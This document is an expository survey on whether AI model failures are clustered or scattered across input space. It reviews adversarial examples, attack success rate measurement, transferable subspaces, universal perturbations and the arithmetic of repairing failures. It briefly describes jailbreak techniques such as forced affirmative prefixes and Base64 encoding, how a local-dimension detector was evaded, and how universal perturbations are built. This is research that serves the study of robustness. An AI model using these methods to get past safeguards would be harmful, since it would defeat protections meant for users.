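# Are Model Failures Clustered or Scattered Across Input Space?

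## What it means for failures to be clustered or scattered, and why it matters for repair

Every AI model gives a wrong or forbidden output on some inputs. For example, an image classifier may label a cat as a dog, or a chat model may explain how to make a poison although its developers trained it to decline. These inputs make up the model's failure set, which researchers usually call the error set when the model is a classifier. People who have to fix a model need to know how this set is arranged as well as how big it is. If the failures fall into a few groups, finding one member of a group may be enough to repair the rest of it, but if they have nothing in common, each repair removes only one failure.

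Software testers have long distinguished how much of a program's input space fails from how the failing inputs are arranged. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) defines a program's failure rate as the share of all possible inputs that fail, and its failure pattern as the locations of those inputs and the shapes they form. Two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand can have entirely different failure patterns.

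Before we can tell whether an AI model's failures are clustered or scattered, we have to decide which inputs count as failures, and this is difficult. Someone has to judge whether a chat model's reply was harmful, whereas a sum has a right answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier evaluation and found one for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the providers' policies forbids. Chat models also sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, handle this by saying that a defence covers an input if the probability of the harmful outcome is below a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold changes the failure set,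 even though the model stays the same.

### Attacks, and how researchers count them

Much of what researchers know about failure sets comes from deliberate searches for failures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration is called a perturbation, and researchers usually limit its size so that, for example, an altered photograph still looks like the original to a person. A universal perturbation is a single change that causes failure on most of the inputs it is added to.

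A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. Often the attacker alters a plain request, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the reply with words of agreement, or by encoding the request in Base64, which represents text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.

The corresponding repair is adversarial training, in which developers collect attacks that work against the model, pair them with the outputs they wanted, and train the model on the pairs so that it resists those attacks. The model may or may not then resist attacks outside the collection.

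Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of either attempts or target requests on which the attack works. These two shares can differ greatly. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 0.98. The 392 comes from a published comparison of two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. One attack scored 0.89 using the best of 392 responses per request, while the other scored 0.31 using a single response per request. A rate near 100% might therefore describe either of two different failure sets, one where the attack reliably works on almost every request, and one where it works on almost every request only about once in a hundred attempts but was repeated many times.

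The same team gave the 160 plain requests, with no attack, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 replies to each at a high-randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Some of these must be requests like the one about dating apps, which a model has no reason to refuse.

Automatic judges also distort the measured rates. In an example from the same paper, two models both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the expected measured rates are 0.6 and 0.46 because the judge overcounts for one model and undercounts for the other.

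### Four senses of "clustered"

To call failures clustered is to assume some measure of closeness between inputs. Researchers use at least four, often without saying which.

- Close as raw inputs. The distance is between the things that enter the model: how much the pixel values differ, or how many characters someone would have to change. A connected part of the failure set under a stated measure is a failure region.
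- Close in the model's activations. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input, and one can treat them as a point in a space. Two prompts with no words in common may land near each other there.
- Alike in a way people can name, such as "photographs taken in snow". A describable subgroup of the data on which a model does worse than average is a slice.
- Shared between models. When an attack found on one model also works on another, it transfers, which suggests that the cause is something the models have in common.

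Failures that share a cause or a description form a failure family, whether or not they lie close together as raw inputs.

A short program shows how these senses differ. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, describe one that takes two whole numbers, X and Y. If both are multiples of 4, it should return X + Y, but the programmer has typed X − Y. In every other case it correctly returns the product. On a grid of inputs, the failures are single points four steps apart, making up about one sixteenth of the grid (the mistake has no effect when Y is 0). Every immediate neighbour of a failing input gives the right answer, so as raw inputs these failures are highly scattered.

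Yet the failures are easy to describe as the inputs where both numbers are multiples of 4. The program computes the remainder when each number is divided by 4, and every failure has the same pair of remainders, (0, 0). Those remainders are the nearest thing this program has to activations. Whether other programs share the failures is a separate question. A copy would inherit all of them, but a second programmer working alone would have no particular reason to make the same mistake. Changing one minus sign to a plus removes every failure at once, whereas a tester who corrected known bad inputs one by one would never finish.

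Conversely, failures can be clustered as raw inputs without belonging to a family that would help anyone find the next failure. When a neural network clearly misclassifies a photograph, sufficiently small changes to the pixels leave the wrong label in place, because the network's output varies continuously with the pixel values. The photograph therefore lies in a connected failure region containing an enormous number of distinct images, which may have nothing notable in common except that they all look like that photograph.

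### Volume and reach

A failure set can fill a tiny share of the input space (its volume) and still come close to every ordinary input (its reach). Suppose the faulty program takes ten whole numbers and fails only when all ten are multiples of 4. One input in $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, fails, so random testing would take about a million tests on average to find a failure. But every whole number is within 2 of a multiple of 4, so an attacker can turn any input into a failure by shifting each of the ten numbers by at most 2.

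Errors can lie close to most inputs without being scattered. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers errors on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere that all lie in a single round cap about one pole, covering 1% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, that cap begins at a height of 0.98 above the equator, and most points are far from it. In high dimensions nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so a cap that holds 1% of it has to extend almost that far down. The height of a random point has a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, and the top 1% of points begins about 2.33 standard deviations above the equator. This is a height of 0.10 for $n = 500$ and 0.023 for $n = 10{,}000$. Most points are therefore much closer to the cap than to another random point, which is typically about 1.4 away. A cap is also the shape that keeps errors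 farthest away on average, so any other arrangement of the same 1% comes at least as close on average.

So finding a failure near every photograph tested is weak evidence that failures are scattered. The sphere may not closely resemble real data, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, that human perception does not follow the usual mathematical distances between pixel values, and that images may lie near a structured surface of much lower dimension. The calculation shows that a single connected region of failures can have a small volume and still lie close to most inputs, but it cannot show that any actual classifier has such a region.

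The volume of failures matters most to ordinary users, who run into them by accident, while attackers care about their reach. A model can be easy to attack even if its average score is excellent, because the average doesn't measure reach.

### The arithmetic of repair

Majumdar and Chavan put numbers on how much grouping is worth. In their simplest case there are $N$ attacks that work against a system. In each round, testing draws one of the $N$ at random, and if it still works, developers repair it. With $k$ attacks still working, each draw has a $k/N$ chance of hitting one, and developers therefore wait $N/k$ rounds on average before they can make another repair. Adding up the waits as $k$ falls from $N$ to 1 gives the expected total:

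$$N\left(\frac{1}{N} + \dots + \frac{1}{2} + 1\right) = N H_N, \qquad H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}.$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, completing all the repairs takes about 7,485 rounds. The first 900 take about 2,300 rounds and the last 100 take nearly 5,200, including 1,000 for the final attack.

Now suppose the 1,000 attacks fall into $m = 10$ patch regions of 100 each. A patch region is the set of failures that a single repair removes. Its members need not be connected in any other way; the multiples of 4 form one. Finding any member clears the whole region, so the same argument gives $m H_m$, or about 29 rounds, roughly 250 times fewer than before. The formula no longer depends on the number of attacks, so the answer would be the same if each region held a million.

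Equal regions are the kind case. More generally, suppose that in any round in which region $i$ still contains a working attack, testing finds one with probability at least $\eta_i$. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the expected number of rounds is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\eta_1} + \frac{1}{\eta_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\eta_m}.$$

If testing finds each of nine regions with probability 0.1 per round and a tenth with probability 0.0001, the nine contribute 90 to the sum and the tenth contributes 10,000. The bound is loose for easy regions (ten regions at 0.1 give 100, against the exact 29 above), but the tenth region does take 10,000 rounds to find on average. Having ninety easy regions instead of nine would hardly change the expected number of rounds needed to find them all.

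A large region of failures can also be rarely found, because the probability of finding it depends on where testers look. A very large family of failures in a language that no tester speaks would have a low $\eta$, at least until the model had users who spoke it.

All of this depends on assumptions that may not hold for a real system, so it is better to check them in each case.

The figure of 29 rounds assumes that every repair clears its whole region. If a repair succeeds only with probability $r$, then $\eta_i r$ replaces $\eta_i$, so a repair that works one time in five multiplies the bound by five, provided that failed attempts do no damage. Researchers have tested whether repairs clear whole regions in a superhuman Go program and in chat models, by repairing some members of a family and then attacking with others. When a model's outputs are random, a single successful retest is only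 weak evidence that the repair worked.

The model holds only if every attack stays covered once it has been covered, but Majumdar and Chavan themselves cite evidence that further fine-tuning can disrupt a language model's safety training. They suggest checking each update against a growing collection of past attacks and against harmless requests that the system must still accept, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made only of attacks.

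Testing can find every region only if each one keeps some lasting chance of being discovered and the set of possible attacks stays finite. Longer conversations and new tools make new attacks possible, so the set can keep growing. If the list of attacks is endless and a defence covers only the first $t$ of them by round $t$, every attack is eventually covered (attack number 1,000 is covered from round 1,000 onward), but in every round some attack still works, and an attacker needs only one.

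### A precedent from ordinary software

This problem arose first in conventional programs. In 1996 Chan and colleagues sorted the patterns of failing inputs into three kinds: point, block and strip. The 2019 review by Chen and colleagues illustrates them with short faulty programs. The slip with the multiples of 4 produces a point pattern. A wrong formula that applies only when X and Y are both between 1 and 9 produces a block, a square of 81 failing inputs. Writing Y ≤ 0 instead of Y ≤ 1 produces a strip, because the program fails along the whole row where Y is 1.

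Chan and colleagues expected blocks and strips to be more common than points, and several independent studies in the review agree. Bishop found that the large majority of the faults he examined produced contiguous failures with sharp edges. Ammann and Knight found locally continuous failure regions in a small study of hypothetical missile-control programs. These were mostly numerical programs, where the distance between two inputs has an obvious meaning, unlike the distance between two paragraphs of English.

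Adaptive random testing makes use of clustering by placing each new test far from earlier tests that found no failure. In experiments, it needed about half as many tests as purely random testing to find a first failure, which is close to the theoretical limit. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) explains that a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure regions, but not their location, can at best halve the number of tests. The saving in the repair arithmetic was 250-fold, which suggests that clustering is far more useful for fixing failures than for finding the first one.

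Rare failure regions also have a precedent in the data on faults in large software systems that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports that about a third of those faults caused errors only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. Fenton and Neil's *Software metrics* (1999) reports that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures users met. Fixing those few faults helps a great deal, but progress then slows. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini show the estimated mean time to the next failure rising from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, a less than fourfold increase, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse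 a bad fix can make a program.

Brady, Anderson and Ball explain why large systems behave this way in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. A fault that appears in a fraction $E_i$ of tests remains after $t$ random tests with probability $e^{-E_i t}$. Frequent faults are therefore removed early, and those left after $t$ tests mostly have rates around $1/t$ or lower. In a large system whose faults have many different rates, the total failure rate falls only as $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant, so doubling the time between failures requires doubling the total amount of testing. The number of remaining faults falls with the logarithm of $t$, so going from 1,000 tests to 10,000 removes about as many faults as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

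Adams's rare faults were easier to tolerate than their counterparts in an AI model for two reasons. First, users triggered them only by chance, whereas an attacker who learns of an input that would otherwise come up once in 5,000 years can enter it immediately. Second, when a fault did surface, a programmer could look for the faulty line of code and tell from it how far the fault extended. A trained network has no such line, so its developers learn the extent of a patch region by attempting a repair and then attacking the model again.

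## Small changes to images: isolated pockets or connected regions

Researchers first studied the shape of a failure set in image classifiers, where the difference between pixel values is an obvious measure of distance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a photograph. Other networks often mislabeled the altered images too, including networks with a different design or different training data.

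*Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) suggested that adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier fail, are so rare that they almost never turn up in a test set, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every test image. It compared these images to the rational numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned this comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative and is wrong only about the rational ones. A number drawn at random from the number line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test. But every number has rational numbers, which the classifier gets wrong, arbitrarily close to it.

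A neural network can't behave exactly like this, because inputs close enough to a clear failure also fail. For a real network, the suggestion amounts to a huge number of tiny, separate pockets of failures. If this were right, developers who fixed one pocket would leave all the others in place. Tanay and Griffin objected that the suggestion gave no mechanism by which training would produce such a strange rule.

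### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a much more ordinary mechanism. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a label based on the total. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the best attack raises every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, this shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about equally large, they shift the total by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so the deliberate change shifts the total about 28 times as much as a random one.

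An attacker makes such a classifier fail by pushing the image across a flat boundary. Everything beyond that boundary gets the wrong label, so the failures form a connected region rather than isolated pockets.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The method moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, people can still read the altered digits, but a deep network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

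They also followed the attack direction outward from a single digit and found that the wrong labels continued over a long stretch of the line. This test can't show how far the failures extend in other directions.

Better evidence against pockets came from transfer, in which an image altered to fool one network also fools another. If each network had its own tiny, precisely located pockets, two networks would seldom fail on the same altered image, and there would be no reason for their wrong labels to match. Goodfellow and colleagues took images that fooled a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The figure for the deep network and the radial basis function network was 54.3%.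 Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a large part of transfer but not all of it.

Taken literally, the linear explanation is false, because a network is not linear over the distance between an image and its altered copy. Many networks divide the input space into pieces and are exactly linear within each one, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the image and its copy lie in different pieces, and that the line between them crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction does. The failure regions could still be broad, since a boundary made of many slightly tilted pieces may be almost flat overall. Testing this requires measuring the regions in many directions at once.

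### Counting the directions that lead to failure

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated the number of dimensions in the adversarial subspace by counting how many mutually perpendicular perturbations of a given length cause a failure.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at some image and let $r$ be a perturbation of length $\epsilon$. If the loss is roughly linear nearby, $r$ raises it by $g \cdot r$. Suppose that the network gives a wrong label once the loss has risen by $\gamma$. The most effective perturbation points along the gradient and raises the loss by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert$. One at an angle $\theta$ to the gradient raises it by $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$, and so it causes a failure if

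$$\cos\theta \ge \alpha, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \lVert g \rVert}.$$

In words, $\alpha$ is the share of the largest possible rise that the attacker actually needs. (The published paper appears to have this fraction upside down. The printed version would be at least 1 whenever an attack is possible, while the lemma that uses it requires a value between 0 and 1.)

How many perpendicular directions can all satisfy this condition? By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between $g$ and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If there are $k$ directions and each contributes at least $\alpha^2$, then $k\alpha^2 \le 1$, and

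$$k \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor.$$

There also can't be more directions than pixels. Within that limit, we can reach the bound by choosing $k$ perpendicular directions that all make the same angle with the gradient, just as the three edges at a cube's corner make the same angle with the diagonal from that corner. Each cosine is then $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is at least $\alpha$.

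For $\alpha = 0.15$, $1/\alpha^2$ is 44.4, so there are 44 such directions. Each is about 81 degrees from the gradient, nearly perpendicular, but a random direction is almost never that close to it, because in 784 dimensions its cosine with the gradient is typically about 0.036.

Since $\gamma$ is unknown, Tramèr and colleagues tried several values for each image and kept the one that produced the most perturbations that actually fooled the network. They then tested these perturbations on a second network. They did this for a pair of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and a pair of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the image. All four networks classified MNIST digits, and the perturbations had length at most 5.

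| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of directions that fooled the first network | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Average number that also fooled the second | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the first | 99% | 80% |
| Random points in the spanned space that fooled the second | 89% | 63% |

For the most vulnerable images, the fully connected network had more than 200 directions. The team also tested classifiers that detect malicious Android apps from 1,000 yes-or-no features. They used a different method here, altering separate groups of at most 10 features, and found 42 independent perturbations on average, of which 22 transferred.

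The success of the random points is the strongest evidence here for connected regions. If the 44 successful directions led to separate pockets, mixtures of those directions would usually fall outside those pockets. In the linear approximation, a mixture with positive weights always raises the loss at least as much as the individual directions do. But a mixture with negative weights may point away from the boundary, so the region is a wedge of the 44-dimensional space, and the 99% presumably refers to points inside it.

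The counts are less reliable. In the formula, $k$ grows with the square of the allowed length, so halving the length from 5 to 2.5 would reduce 44 directions to 11. A length of 5 is fairly large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18. Tramèr and colleagues also clipped altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which can make perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular. The widely repeated figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair, whereas the convolutional pair shared about two.

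### Why the same images fool different models

Transfer would be easy to explain if different models had nearly the same boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether they do by moving away from each test image in a straight line and recording where each model's label changed. They used three directions: towards the nearest image of another class, towards an adversarial example, and towards a random point that the model assigned to a different class.

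In most cases, the decision boundaries of two models were closer to each other than to the image. For a neural network on MNIST, the boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64 away from the image on average, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. An attacker who changes the image slightly more than is needed to fool one model will therefore usually fool both. The exception was when the attack was crafted using a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, where the gaps between boundaries were much larger.

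Some of this agreement comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and without using any model, shifted each test digit by a length of 4 along the difference between them, towards the other class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Accurate models tend to rely on this difference between the averages, so they share the weakness.

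Models that rely on different features needn't share their failures. To show this, the team altered images of 3s and 7s by giving two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue because neither pixel alone indicates the digit. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels together and identify the digit from the sign of the product. An ordinary gradient attack still easily fooled the linear model, and tampering with the two pixels easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other model. On the original images, more than 60% of attacks had transferred between the two types. Transfer is therefore evidence that two models have learned similar features, and a model can have broad failure regions that no other model shares.

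### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested attacks that could change an image only within a randomly chosen subspace. This bears on whether an attacker needs access to a few special directions, as the count of 44 might suggest. For each image they drew a new subspace, for example by picking some of the pixel values at random and freezing the rest, and searched it for the best attack. They used networks of several sizes, the largest being a ResNet50, a common 50-layer convolutional network with 150,528 input dimensions, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection.

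Attacks restricted to a subspace became much less successful only when it had fewer than about 10% of the input dimensions, and even then the attacker could compensate with larger changes. Let $f$ be the fraction of dimensions available and $\epsilon$ the limit on the size of the perturbation. Success depends on $\epsilon\sqrt{f}$ if the limit applies to the perturbation's total length, and on $\epsilon f$ if it applies to the change in each pixel value. An attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the length, or a hundred times the change per pixel value, to succeed as often as an unrestricted attacker.

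The rule for length follows from the same geometry as the count of directions. A random subspace with a fraction $f$ of the dimensions captures about $\sqrt{f}$ of the gradient's length, so the best attack inside it has a cosine of about $\sqrt{f}$ with the full gradient. This attack works if $\sqrt{f} \ge \alpha$, or $f \ge \alpha^2$. For $\alpha = 0.15$, this is 2.25% of the dimensions, or about 18 out of 784. So in the linear approximation, if an image has 44 perpendicular failure directions, a random subspace with 1/44 of the dimensions is usually enough for an attack.

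This is hard to reconcile with small pockets. A random subspace through the image would almost certainly miss any particular pocket, so there would have to be an enormous number of them, and their arrangement would have to happen to produce the same scaling as a nearly flat boundary.

### A detector based on local dimension

If adversarial examples lie in regions with unusually many dimensions, perhaps a detector could recognise them by this. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, built one. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, so by counting neighbours at two distances one can work out the dimension of the space they fill. Ma and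 colleagues estimated it from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to a point's $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.7. Distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give an estimate of 12.5, because in a space of many dimensions most neighbours are almost equally far away.

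Ma and colleagues reasoned that ordinary images lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions, and that an attacker, who can alter every pixel, pushes an image off its surface. The altered image's neighbours should then come from several surfaces and spread over more dimensions. They estimated the number of dimensions around each image from the activations in each layer of a network, using as few as 20 neighbours from a random batch of 100 images, and trained a classifier on these estimates to detect adversarial examples. The estimates were significantly higher for adversarial examples than for normal images, especially in the deeper layers, and the classifier generally outperformed earlier detectors on five attacks and three datasets.

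This reasoning has a gap because the neighbours in the formula are ordinary training images. The estimate therefore describes how those images are arranged around an adversarial example and doesn't directly measure the failure region that contains it.

The detector soon failed against other attacks. Ma and colleagues had trained it on images from a leading attack, by Carlini and Wagner, set to its lowest confidence, so the altered images were only just across the boundary. Athalye and colleagues found that images pushed further across could evade it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, then tested the detector after training it on the exact attack and confidence level it would face. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it caught 89% of the low-confidence Carlini and Wagner images, but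 only 43% at a confidence setting of 20. Against a related attack called EAD, which also limits the sum of the pixel changes, it caught as few as 43% even at the lowest setting.

Training on all five confidence levels together made the detector worse. It caught no more than 45% of the images for any attack and setting, and its detection rate on low-confidence images fell from 89% to 45%. If high dimension marked the whole failure region, training on examples from further inside should have helped. The detector seems instead to have learned what images just across the boundary look like under one attack.

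Images made to fool a different network were also hard to detect. With EAD at its highest setting on MNIST, the detector caught 31% of them, and the network classified fewer than 1% correctly after the detector had run. So failures can form a connected region in pixel space without producing a pattern in the activations that a simple detector can use.

### Measurements on larger networks

The early counts came from small digit classifiers. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) made a more careful count on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 dimensions. For each of 100 test images, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, then for the smallest one perpendicular to it, and so on up to 50. The search kept the pixels in range and the directions perpendicular at the same time, so it needed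 no clipping afterwards. They then measured the distance to the boundary in 100 random directions within the space these perturbations spanned.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly as Paiton and colleagues added directions, with most of the increase in the first few. For normally trained networks, even the 50th perturbation was too small to notice. Between the chosen directions, the distance usually varied smoothly, as it would along one continuous boundary, though in some cases the boundary was much further away. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated.

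However, their measurements leave out many directions. They reported a distance only when the boundary lay within the valid range of pixel values, and for normally trained networks this happened in as few as 40% of the random directions. We should expect some directions to be missing, since near a flat boundary half of all directions lead away from it. The result is better evidence for broad wedges of failure around an image than for failure in every direction.

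Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion that the regions are broad therefore holds for these larger networks, but their numbers don't apply to them. Paiton and colleagues stopped at 50 directions because of the computation required, so 50 is a lower limit for their networks. They also looked for the smallest perturbations they could find, whereas Tramèr and colleagues counted all those within a fixed length, so the two totals are difficult to compare.

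*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports much larger numbers, but for a different set: all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then calculated how many dimensions the samples spread over. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they used a similar threshold and found more than 135,000 of 150,528, even when the caption was gibberish. Real photographs of one class spread over only about 10 or 20 dimensions.

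They infer that each class fills so much of the image space that every image lies close to every class. This is strong evidence of how far each class extends, but it doesn't settle whether the failures are connected, because very many separate pockets scattered evenly through the space would give an equally high figure. In the least robust networks, the search hardly had to move from the starting noise, so the samples were bound to be almost as spread out as the noise. *Adversarial Examples Target Topological Holes in Deep Networks* (Gebhart and Schrater, 2019) describes failures as exploiting "holes" that are effectively dense in the input space. This resembles the original pocket hypothesis, but a single connected region can also come close to every input, as the cap on the sphere does.

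The activations of vision-language models show signs of further grouping. *T-VSS* (2026) compares clean and attacked versions of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, each with 63 randomly altered copies, and reports that an attack shifts the activations of a photograph's copies in partly the same direction. This doesn't show that different photographs share a direction.

### What adversarial training does to the regions

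Broad regions should be easier to repair than isolated pockets, because one training example can represent many nearby failures. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign attacks, which they regenerated as the network changed, and its error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The failures were close to the training images, but random changes almost never pointed towards them.

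The fall to 17.9% may overstate how much adversarial training repaired the network. Tramèr and colleagues found that such training increased the average distance between a network's boundary and an undefended network's boundary, measured in the adversarial direction, only from 0.32 to 0.63. An attack of length 5 made on the undefended network could still cross both. They argued that adversarial training often leaves the boundary roughly where it was and mainly spoils the gradient that attackers use to find it. This can't be the whole explanation for the 2014 result, since that network also misclassified only 19.6% of the attacks made on its undefended predecessor.

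More recent training does move the boundary. It was flatter and further from the images in Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, and the perturbations became visible at around the 20th direction. For eight of the ten classes, the wrong labels near an image were also spread more evenly than in normally trained networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that in the more robust ones each class spread over fewer dimensions, down to about 250 in the best. One of these networks labels 71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when attackers may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. For the other 29%, it either gets the original image wrong or still has a failure within that distance.

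## One perturbation that fools a classifier on most images

The same change to the pixels can often lead into the broad failure regions around many different photographs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one fixed pattern of small pixel changes for each of six image classifiers. Adding the pattern to new photographs changed the label on 78% to 94% of them, depending on the classifier, although people could hardly see the difference.

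### How to build a universal perturbation

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern, $v = 0$, and visits a set of photographs in turn. If adding $v$ to photograph $x_i$ already changes its label, the algorithm moves on. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that pushes $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary, and updates the pattern:

$$v \leftarrow P(v + \Delta v_i).$$

Here $P$ brings the total back within the size limit. If the limit applies to each pixel value, $P$ reduces any value above the limit to the limit itself, and if it applies to the total length, $P$ scales the whole pattern down. The algorithm makes several passes and stops when $v$ changes the labels of a chosen share of the photographs. It worked well in practice, but a step that fools one photograph can undo progress on another, and Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Universal Adversarial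 Training* that the process is not guaranteed to converge.

For their main results, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten per class, and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tested each pattern on all six networks with 50,000 other photographs. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of photographs whose label changed.

| Built on | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
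|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 63.4 |
| VGG-19 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| VGG-F | 42.1 | 42.1 | 93.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| CaffeNet | 39.9 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 93.3 | 47.7 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 39.2 | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 45.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 84.0 |

Every pattern fooled each of the other networks on at least 39% of images, so part of the weakness is common to all six. Transfer was strongest between networks of similar design, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, so the weakness also depends partly on design.

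A fooling rate differs from an error rate because it also counts changed labels on photographs that the network had already mislabelled, even when the pattern corrects them. Shafahi and colleagues therefore measured accuracy instead. Their faster method, which adjusts the pattern to raise the average loss over a batch of photographs, cut VGG-16's accuracy from 70.9% to 22.5%.

The algorithm needs few photographs. A pattern built from 500, fewer than one per class, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new photographs. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) reports that a later method reached about 60% on one network with 64 photographs. If the directions that cause failure were different for each photograph, a pattern fitted to so few would rarely work on others.

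### The directions that different images share

To find out what the photographs have in common, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes the label of each photograph $x$. This perturbation is normal to the decision boundary, meaning that it meets the boundary at a right angle. They scaled all these normals to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

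$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\lVert r(x_1)\rVert} \;\dots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\lVert r(x_n)\rVert}\right].$$

A singular value decomposition of $N$ lists perpendicular directions in order of their singular values, which measure how much of the columns each direction accounts for. In a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so the first direction accounts for everything. The singular values would fall slowly if the normals were unrelated, but for CaffeNet they fell quickly, so a fairly small number of directions accounted for most of the normals.

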